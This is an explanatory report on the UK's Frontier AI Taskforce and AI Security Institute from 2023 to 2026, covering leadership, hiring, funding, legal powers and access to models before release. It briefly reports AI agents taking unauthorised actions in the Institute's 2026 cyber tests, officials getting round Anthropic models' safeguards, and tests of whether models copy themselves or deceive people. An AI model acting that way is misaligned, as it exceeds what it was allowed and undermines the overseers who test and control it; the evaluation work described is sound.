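# From the UK Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Security Institute: staff, research agenda and changing priorities, 2023 to 2026

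## What the Taskforce and the Institute are

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI, and pass their findings to ministers, the national security agencies and the companies that build the models. Much of this testing consists of evaluations, which are structured attempts to find out what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a corporate network. The staff also attack safeguards, the refusals and filters that developers use to try to stop people from misusing a model. In April 2026 the AI minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the Institute's role was to build an evidence base on AI risks for the government's decisions, and that it had tested more than 30 models.

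The Institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023. It has worked under three prime ministers and changed its name once. Since July 2026 it has belonged to a different department from the one that founded it.

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is an AI system trained on a very large body of data that can do many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of the annual State of AI report, was to answer directly to the Prime Minister, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to oversee AI research*.

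By early September the body had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023), its first progress report, came out on 7 September and covered a new advisory board drawn from AI research and national security, the recruitment of researchers, partnerships with technical organisations and the coming international summit on AI safety.

That summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and on its last day Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, presented the Institute as a permanent version of the Taskforce. Hogarth stayed as chair, and the advisory board moved to the Institute too. The Institute also got priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of supercomputers. Its mission was to prevent surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI,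 and its first task was to build a system for testing new models, including open-source ones, before their release. The government defined the risks broadly, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, and the Institute became the report's secretariat.

On 14 February 2025 the Institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), renamed it the AI Security Institute (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, 2025). Ten days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the change to Parliament in a written statement that focused on national security and crime (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

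The Institute changed departments in July 2026, when Andy Burnham, on becoming prime minister, abolished DSIT and shared out its work. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, places the Institute in the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the other departments. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* names the destination more narrowly, as the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The two descriptions are compatible because that office includes core Cabinet Office functions as well as 10 Downing Street. Descriptions of the Institute as part of DSIT are therefore out of date, including the one still at the foot of its own website at the end of November 2026.

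The same reorganisation created an "AI Taskforce", which is different from the 2023 Taskforce. The new body directs the government's whole AI strategy, prioritising growth and public services, and does not test models. Lord Vallance chairs it. Oliver Ilott, the Institute's founding director, is the official in charge, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

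### What became of the Taskforce's other jobs

The original Taskforce had three jobs: researching the safety of frontier models, finding uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening the UK's own AI capability. Sunak mixed these aims in his remarks in June 2023, speaking in the same week of a duty to develop AI safely and of economic growth, health care and education.

The Institute took on only the safety part of the Taskforce's work. When the government set it up in November 2023, its job was to test models, research their risks and inform policymakers. It had no role in bringing AI into public services or building up British AI firms. This narrowing came more than a year before the Institute became the AI Security Institute, so the renaming cannot explain it.

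Work on both of the other aims continued elsewhere. Work on AI in public services continued in the Incubator for AI, a government team that joined DSIT with the Government Digital Service after the 2024 election, according to Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* (2026). In July 2026 responsibility for adopting AI in the public sector passed to the Cabinet Office, where the new AI Taskforce leads it.

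Of the later programmes, the Sovereign AI Fund most clearly pursues the aim of national capability. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026) describes it as a £500 million fund, launched in April 2026 to invest in domestic companies such as the drug-discovery firm Isomorphic Labs, and reports that Burnham's changes split the fund's governance between two departments. Neither Computer Weekly nor Raconteur traces these programmes back to the Taskforce, so it is safer to treat them as later programmes with the same aims than as its direct successors. Safety testing and public-sector adoption were separated in 2023 but came back under one department when the Incubator for AI joined DSIT in 2024. The 2026 reorganisation moved responsibility for both to the Cabinet Office.

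### Legal position

The Institute is not a regulator and cannot block a release or require a company to hand over a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release, but say its operating model depends on companies' goodwill and has come under threat for that reason.

The Institute has relied on voluntary cooperation from the start, and the government's launch announcement mentioned companies that had agreed to partner with it. Companies decide what to share, and accounts of how much they share differ. The AI Security Institute claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. According to a New York Times report from May 2026, republished in Malaysia by The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026),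 its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both accounts can be true if companies discuss their safety practices but not their training methods. The Institute has no legal power to make them share more.

This arrangement came under pressure from several sides during 2026. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when harms appear. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the group's argument that the AI Security Institute has world-class technical capacity but nothing connects its findings to regulatory action. The AI Security Institute can report a bad test result but cannot act on it as a regulator could.

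Narayan defended the voluntary system that summer, after AI agents took unauthorised actions during the Institute's cyber tests. He declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

In October the government moved some way towards compelling AI companies to cooperate. In a critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reported that ministers had tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause is not yet law, and MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still found such powers missing a month later. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety,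 including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a power to stop.

### To whom the Institute answers

Hogarth reported to the Prime Minister when he chaired the Taskforce. The Institute then answered to the secretary of state at DSIT, and since July 2026 it has answered to ministers in the Cabinet Office. Narayan, the minister for AI, attends cabinet and holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

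Parliament has less control over the Institute, though committees of MPs can ask it for evidence. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee, which was gathering evidence on AI, business and the future of the workforce, asked for a meeting. On 7 September its chair, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote to the Institute's director that the Institute had not confirmed the request until that week, and that the date it offered fell in the party conference recess, when members would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote. He asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by 15 September, and copied the letter to Narayan.

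DSIT was abolished and the director changed during the delay, which may explain some of it. Oversight is also awkward, because Byrne's committee examines the business department while the Institute belongs to the Cabinet Office. The MPs most interested in the Institute's work therefore do not scrutinise its parent department.

The Institute's advice nonetheless reaches the prime minister. Late in 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the committee of MPs that questions the prime minister, that the Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them. According to the Associated Press report of that session, carried by WSOC-TV (2026), he promised to make control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Institute's advice is harder for outsiders to judge because it shares much of its research only with certain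 government agencies and companies.

### Directors, staff and money

Ilott ran the Institute from its founding until his promotion to interim director general for AI at DSIT. In late 2025, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont would replace him. Beaumont came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, where he had been chief AI officer (UK government, *Adam Beaumont*). Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology officer, had by then also become the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

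Henry de Zoete succeeded Beaumont in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported de Zoete's appointment as director, Beaumont's return to GCHQ and the appointment of Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI and had led the work to set up the Institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell had been head of safety in the Taskforce and then deputy director of the Institute's research unit, according to his official biography, the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*.

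Burnikell's present title is less clear. On 30 November 2026 the Institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and its website introduced the pair as "AISI's Directors". The August 2026 announcement and Byrne's September letter had both used the title of director only for de Zoete. Burnikell may have become joint director during the autumn, or the website may have used the plural loosely for two senior officials.

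Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Within about ten weeks, the Institute had a new parent department and a new director, and had lost its full-time chief technology officer. Hogarth, who remained chair through the July changes, warned at the time that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random.

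| Period | Head | Official budget | Official headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to November 2023 (Taskforce) | Ian Hogarth, chair | £100m, announced as a single sum | – |
| November 2023 to late 2025 | Oliver Ilott, founding director (Transformer) | – | – |
| Late 2025 to August 2026 | Adam Beaumont, interim director (UK government) | £66m per financial year (AI Security Institute, June 2026) | More than 100 technical staff (AI Security Institute, June 2026) |
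| From August 2026 | Henry de Zoete, director (Byrne) | – | – |

The dashes in the table mark earlier years without comparable official figures, so the table can't show a rate of growth. The figure of £66 million a year is consistent with an outside report. The Associated Press put the American counterpart's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the Institute's budget, which implies roughly £60 million. The New York Times gave a much larger sum, £360 million of government money, without stating a period. This is probably a total over several years, since it would last about five and a half years at £66 million a year.

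The same newspaper counted roughly 100 employees in all. That is probably too low, because the Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams.

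## Hiring researchers into government

When Ian Hogarth arrived at DSIT in June 2023, the department employed about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused his PhD that April to join the government. Eleven months later the Institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Hogarth described this growth in four progress reports, dated September and October 2023 and February and May 2024. They are the fullest public record of the early team, but Hogarth also used them to recruit, inviting readers in each one to apply for a job.

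### From one researcher to thirty

The Taskforce began with people who could help without giving up their existing jobs, probably because the Bletchley summit was less than five months away when Hogarth started.

In September 2023 Hogarth announced an advisory board of seven. Two members were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI and then co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. The board also included Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and, as vice-chair, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who also chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, and was helping to prepare the summit for Sunak. The other three came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Matt Collins, a deputy national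 security adviser, and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The government added the word "security" to the Institute's name some 17 months later.

The first research leaders came on loan from universities. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and remained an associate professor there. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on deep learning and alignment, helped plan the research programme before the summit. Ilott came from Downing Street to run the organisation. He had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team and, unlike the researchers, knew how to get things done in Whitehall.

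By then the Taskforce had also hired researchers directly. Some had worked at Microsoft or Google DeepMind, and others at three AI safety research groups: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Hogarth did not name the researchers or say how many there were.

In his October report, Hogarth named two other well-known recruits. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had worked on the governance of highly capable AI, including safety protocols for future models. Rumman Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems for social harms, and had led a machine learning ethics team at Twitter. She was to work on safety infrastructure and evaluating AI's effects on society.

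Three months later, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the institute had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. He also announced two more research directors. Geoffrey Irving had led a safety team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, had worked with DeepMind since its early days and took over the work on societal impacts.

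The same report said that Krueger had gone back to academic work and advocacy after six months, and that Chowdhury had left her role to concentrate on other projects, with a promise of some future collaboration. Of the four research leaders Hogarth had named in 2023, only Gal and Leung remained. In a commentary for the trade body techUK, *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, Buckley (2024) called Chowdhury's departure a notable loss.

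By May 2024 the Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and Leung had become chief technology officer, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The number of researchers had grown by about seven in just over three months. At that pace the Institute would have missed its year-end target.

### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured hiring in an unusual way, by adding up the years that each member of the research team had spent in frontier AI. He promised to hold himself accountable for the total, and in February 2024 he called it the Institute's "core KPI", or main performance measure.

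| Date | Collective experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 |
| September 2023 | More than 50 years | – |
| October 2023 | 150 years | – |
| January to February 2024 | 168 years | 23 |
| May 2024 | – | More than 30 |

Total years of experience was a suitable measure in June 2023, because the department lacked people who understood how companies build and test these models, and hiring graduates can't raise such a total quickly. If the 168 years and the 23 researchers refer to the same people, they averaged a little over seven years each, which is a lot in a field this young.

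The measure has weaknesses, though. Hogarth never defined frontier AI experience or explained whether someone who divided the week between Oxford and Whitehall counted in full. One senior person could raise the total considerably. Irving, who by Hogarth's account had eight years in machine learning, would count for as much as eight people with a year each. The measure also leaves out other kinds of expertise. Testing for misuse depends on people such as biologists who can judge whether a model's advice would really help someone make a pathogen, and they may have no experience of frontier AI. The total doesn't show how many models the team tested or how well.

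The researchers' total experience also grew much more slowly after the summit. It rose by 100 years in the seven weeks before the October report and by 18 between November and January, while Krueger and Chowdhury were leaving. The May report gave the number of researchers but not their total experience. By then the Institute had published its first test results and released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so Hogarth could report on output instead, in a part of the report he introduced with the words "and now we ship".

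### Partner organisations

A team of this size could not build tests for every risk before the summit, so the Taskforce brought in outside groups. It had 11 partners by the end of October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024. The progress reports list 14 of them.

| Partner | Announced | Work |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | September 2023 | Assessing risks just beyond the current frontier |
| Redwood Research and RAND | September 2023 | Supporting the same assessment |
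| Trail of Bits | September 2023 | Studying cybersecurity risks from frontier AI |
| Collective Intelligence Project | September 2023 | Developing social evaluations |
| Center for AI Safety | September 2023 | Connecting the Taskforce with the wider scientific community |
| Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific | By October 2023 | No task given in the progress reports |
| Apollo Research | October 2023 | Understanding how humans might lose control of AI systems |
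| OpenMined | October 2023 | Building infrastructure for safety research across governments and research groups |
| Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse | February 2024 | Helping to build the Institute's evaluations |

Several partners brought experience that almost nobody in government had. ARC Evals had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether they could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at the security firm Trail of Bits, had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's programming model. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs new ways of governing technology, seconded its two founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to the Taskforce.

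Partnerships were quick to arrange but left much of the expertise outside government. Hogarth also wanted researchers inside government, and wrote in September 2023 that the aim was to give them the same resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, including computing power and access to the companies' models.

### Pay and hiring rules

Hogarth wrote in October 2023 that "we can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", and he described persuading leading researchers to join as the hardest part of building the Taskforce.

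The Institute still paid far more than the rest of the civil service. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* compared the salaries in the Institute's first adverts, £85,000 to £135,000, with an average of about £39,000 for civil servants in London. The Institute reached these salaries by adding a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. In an advert for research scientists, it offered a base salary of £42,495 at level 4, the lowest grade advertised, plus an allowance of £42,505 to £52,505, which made up more than half of the total. At level 6, the base salary was £68,770 and total pay reached £135,000.

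The allowance raised pay without changing the civil service's ordinary scales. Adverts from 2026, copied by Jobs Radar, put most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, but set the employer's pension contribution at 28.97% of base salary, excluding the allowance. Many of the jobs were also temporary. DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024), for example, advertised a contract of 18 to 24 months.

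When DSIT looked for a new head of the Institute in 2026, its job advert, *Director AISI*, listed a salary of £100,000, less than a senior researcher there could earn. That year AISI also advertised for a pay and reward lead to develop "non-standard reward approaches", and described the work as a top priority for its director and chief technology officer.

Hiring rules were a separate problem. By law, the civil service must fill jobs through fair and open competition, which is slow. The researchers the Institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil service hiring and can make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them.

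In 2024 the Institute asked the Commission for help, and together they tried out "class approvals". With these, the Commission approves a type of post in advance, and the department can then fill it without open competition or separate permission for each person. In return the Institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on the people it hired. The Commission later raised the number of these appointments DSIT could make and extended class approvals to other organisations.

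The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 temporary appointments at the Institute between April and October 2025, each for 24 months. Pay Band 2 is the level of a director in an ordinary department, but people can qualify for the list by either salary or rank, so it includes research engineers and software engineers as well as the head of testing, the head of alignment and the chief information security officer.

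The favourable account of this scheme comes from the two bodies that designed it, and neither has published a comparison with open competition. The two-year terms also mean that the Institute has to recruit constantly to stay the same size, a problem its researchers' former employers do not have. The people who joined in spring 2025 will reach the end of their terms in spring 2027 unless the Institute extends them.

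In May 2024 Hogarth announced an office in San Francisco, close to most of the leading AI companies. The office was meant to help the Institute work with its American counterpart and hire people who would not move to London. Recruitment there had not begun when he wrote.

### Why researchers came, and who left

Irving's *Why I joined AISI* (October 2024) gives the fullest explanation of why a senior researcher accepted these terms. He thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to see the risks and uncertainties clearly in order to act on them. He also thought he could do more good in government than in a company, because very few senior technical people worked close to policy. He had asked many people for advice, and all but one had recommended the Institute.

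Irving's third, more personal motive was his discomfort that safety research inside a company also helps the company build stronger models faster. He believed that this tradeoff was often justified, but called the move to the Institute a relief. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*, he added that economic pressure made it hard to put safety first, even for companies that wanted to.

Leung gave a related reason. According to *Jade Leung*, Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, she took "a big pay cut" when she left OpenAI and thought it worthwhile because decisions about AI systems belonged with a body that represented the public. Both accounts come from senior people trying to recruit others, and Irving ended his post by asking readers to apply. Junior researchers may have had more ordinary reasons, such as good pay by public-sector standards and unusual access to new models.

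Most of the best-known researchers who have left did not go to AI companies. Krueger returned to academia. Irving left in 2026 to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. In *Reflections on AISI*, his farewell post, he wrote that he would start a non-profit for alignment research and stay on as an adviser to the Institute. He thought government friction had lessened during his two years there because good results had earned the Institute more freedom.

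The clearest case of a move to a frontier developer is that of Clifford, the advisory board's vice-chair in 2023. In September 2026 he gave up the chair of ARIA because he had taken a job at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Institute tests. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported no evidence or allegation of impropriety, and both ARIA and Anthropic said that an ethical wall between his roles had held. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* noted that Sunak works with Anthropic too, and complained that the company had gained a lobbyist with the phone number of every politician and official who mattered.

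None of this shows how often researchers leave for industry. The Commission's list covers people joining the Institute, and there is no matching list of where they go when they leave. Hogarth promised in 2023 that staff would be subject to the civil service's business appointment rules, which govern the jobs officials take after leaving government.

### One circle of experts?

Criticism of these choices began before the summit. Some of it concerned effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Part of the movement considers the risk that AI could destroy humanity one of the world's most urgent problems, and its donors had funded much of the research on that risk.

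On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) published an investigation by The Citizens, a journalism non-profit. It listed several connections:

- Krueger had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to effective altruism.
- Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He had also advised Open Philanthropy, a large donor in the movement, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
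- Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First.
- Google had given about $10 million since 2016 to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

DSIT did not answer when the investigators asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, or how the department's rules on conflicts of interest worked in practice.

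Some of these connections matter much more than others. Google's grants went to a research institute, not to Bengio personally, and many university AI departments take such money. Hassabis's stake in Clifford's company is more serious because the Taskforce would be testing DeepMind's models. Christiano's position was awkward because he advised a body that had taken on ARC Evals, a team from the organisation he had co-founded. But The Citizens did not identify any test or decision that these ties altered.

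Critics also objected that the government had stopped listening to some of its advisers. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that in September 2023 the government dismissed the eight independent advisers of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The board had once seemed likely to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms. A former senior official at the centre told The Next Web (2023) that there had been no political will to bring its work into the public sector. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, argued that organisations concerned with catastrophic risk were already well funded and often connected to technology companies, and that the summit's focus added to their influence.

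A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had shaped its AI policy. Michael Levine of Open Philanthropy argued that people in the movement had warned about AI before today's AI companies existed, and that many of the groups Open Philanthropy funded supported strong regulation against the industry's wishes. Irving's reasons for leaving industry fit that description, and people can belong to the same social circle as the companies' staff while distrusting the companies.

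In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a House of Lords committee warned of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee. It said that relying on a narrow group of experts could cause this even without lobbying. The committee examined Hogarth's position because he and his investment firm had put money into AI companies. DSIT had announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. The committee found no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and later changes in policy. It was less satisfied with the public information, because DSIT had set no deadline for confirming that the sales were complete. It recommended a public statement within six months of such appointments, and systematic outside challenge to policy.

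The government replied in May 2024 that everyone joining the Institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which the department then managed under an agreed process. According to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote back that protection against capture "needs to go beyond declaring interests". Her argument was stronger, because declaring an interest such as shares in OpenAI does not help if all the researchers share the same view of which risks matter.

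The researchers certainly came from a narrow range of backgrounds. Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and ARC all belong to a small field concerned with severe risks from advanced AI. Vacancies also circulated in that field, for instance in *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute* on the Effective Altruism Forum. But they appeared on LinkedIn too, and the pool of candidates was small to begin with, because few people outside the companies had ever tested a frontier model. The advisory board was more mixed and included security officials and a doctor, but judging by the biographies that Hogarth published, none of its members specialised in discrimination, employment or consumer rights.

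### What hiring did to the research themes

Recruitment does not seem to have determined the Taskforce's agenda, since two of its themes appeared before its researchers did. In the September 2023 report, Hogarth named cybersecurity and biosecurity as the risks that made testing urgent, when Gal had yet to start. Both were natural concerns for a body with three security officials on its board.

That autumn, Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* described two engineering jobs that also followed from the earlier decision to test models in-house. One required excellent knowledge of training, prompting and evaluating the latest systems, and the other required long experience of building software.

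The work on loss of control seems to owe more to the people and groups involved. ARC Evals, Redwood Research and Apollo Research specialised in the subject, and it was one of four covered by the Taskforce's demonstrations at Bletchley, along with misuse, societal harm and unpredictable progress. Krueger had helped to plan the programme, but the work did not depend on any one person, and the Institute continued after he left to test whether models could copy themselves, deceive people or build more powerful AI.

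Work on society changed more when its leader changed. Chowdhury's expertise was in social harms, and Hogarth had engaged the Collective Intelligence Project to build social evaluations. When Summerfield took over in February 2024, Hogarth described the theme as the study of how dealing with AI affects people and what tasks they use it for, which was closer to psychology than to campaigning. Of the four themes announced that month, it was the only one missing from the tests the Institute published in May, which covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. Societal work continued, though, and two of the 15 senior posts on the Commission's 2025 list belong to it.

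The strongest evidence that one person created a research theme concerns Irving. Before accepting the job, he asked what he would do, since colleagues already had evaluations covered. Somebody asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with ideas. He soon spent most of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. Shortly after he arrived, the Institute set up a team for them, which it later split into several. In April 2025 the head of alignment joined through one of the Commission's exceptions.

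Irving also made a version of the critics' complaint. In 2026 he wrote that safety teams in AI companies work within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. He had shared some of that outlook when he left DeepMind, assuming that most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside the companies and that he was giving it up to advise on policy. He now called this "a bad take".

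## Getting access to models before release

The Institute cannot require companies to share their models, so it relies on their promises to do so. The government obtained the first of these before the Institute existed. On 12 June 2023 Sunak told London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. He did not say how early, or what government researchers could do with the models.

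### The promises and how far companies kept them

At Bletchley that November, a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, joined governments in backing tests of new models before and after release. The arrangement was not legally binding. In May 2024, at the next summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks. On outside testing, they promised only to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators or their home governments. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, this wording gave the Institute no claim of its own to test their models.

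In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing the Institute to explain what its tests were, how long they would take and what would happen to the results. In April Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the Institute anything close to access before release. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice.

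The AI Security Institute's first published results, in May 2024, came from tests of models that were already public. This fits Politico's account but does not prove it, because the Institute could have tested unreleased models and kept the findings private.

Access improved that summer. Anthropic let the Institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, a year after Sunak's speech. The government later signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind in December. These state intentions but are not legally binding. According to eWeek, Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the Institute was getting all three companies' recent core frontier models before deployment.

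### What access can mean

A company that promises access to a model can provide it in very different ways. The simplest is to let testers use the model as customers will, through a chat window or a programming interface. This shows how the finished product behaves, but if the model refuses to help with a cyber attack, testers learn little about how well it could have helped.

To measure a model's skill, testers need a version without some or all of its safeguards. During the cyber tests of July 2026, the Institute switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests, and gave the models internet access. eWeek pointed out that these conditions make it harder to apply the results to ordinary customers. Testers also fine-tune models, training them on extra examples either to bring out abilities that prompting misses or to see how easily someone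 could train away their refusals.

Testing safeguards calls for inside information. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given the Institute versions of its models that do not refuse requests, prototypes of its safeguards, and the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. Attackers would have none of this, but it lets testers find weak points faster.

Access is also of little use without enough time for testing. Testers have to build tasks, run them repeatedly and try several ways to get the model to perform at its best, and the company may still be changing the model as they work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for its own staff and outside testers from months to days.

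### Joint tests with the American institute

The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute at the same time as Britain. The two governments signed a memorandum in April 2024 under which the institutes would share information, develop common methods and run at least one joint test on a public model. The British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and passed the results to the American institute. In August the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release, so both governments could test the same unreleased model.

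They did so twice before the end of 2024.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Public release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Institutes' report | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Areas tested | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| Time for testing | Described as limited | Described as limited |

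The institutes warned that more time and resources could have broadened their findings. They published both reports after the models were released, so only the companies could act on the results beforehand. Only the report on Claude covered safeguards.

### The International Network and the change of names

The British Institute extended its cooperation beyond America in May 2024, when it announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart. In November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members ran their first joint exercise on Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download, so they did not need permission to test it. The Network helps institutes compare methods, but it has no unreleased models to share with them.

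The word "safety" then disappeared from several names. Britain dropped it in February 2025, and that June the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Joint work with companies continued, and both bodies tested OpenAI's safeguards in 2025. By November 2026 the American body had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

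The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name appears in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, which announced a memorandum between the British and Australian institutes in May 2026. The institutes will share findings about frontier models, work on common testing methods and possibly exchange staff. These exchanges are useful, but they do not give either institute access to a model that a company or the American government wants to withhold.

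### The dispute of September and October 2026

In June 2026 the US government temporarily barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after American officials found a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. This account comes from Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. By August, according to the same summary, the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect Britain.

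Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. The following week the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to the Institute, although American organisations had it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time the Institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. If Politico's report about early 2024 was right, it was only the first time since Anthropic had started granting access.

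Early coverage presented the decision as Anthropic's own. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had declined to submit its model. Some UK government officials suspected that the US government had asked it to decline, but the Financial Times could not confirm this.

Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. In the reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help reduce them, but he neither confirmed nor denied that the Institute had missed the model. The Cabinet Office pointed to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the Institute had tested before its release the previous week.

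De Zoete was more direct in a letter to Byrne's committee that month, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the Institute's trusted relationships still let it test a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry.

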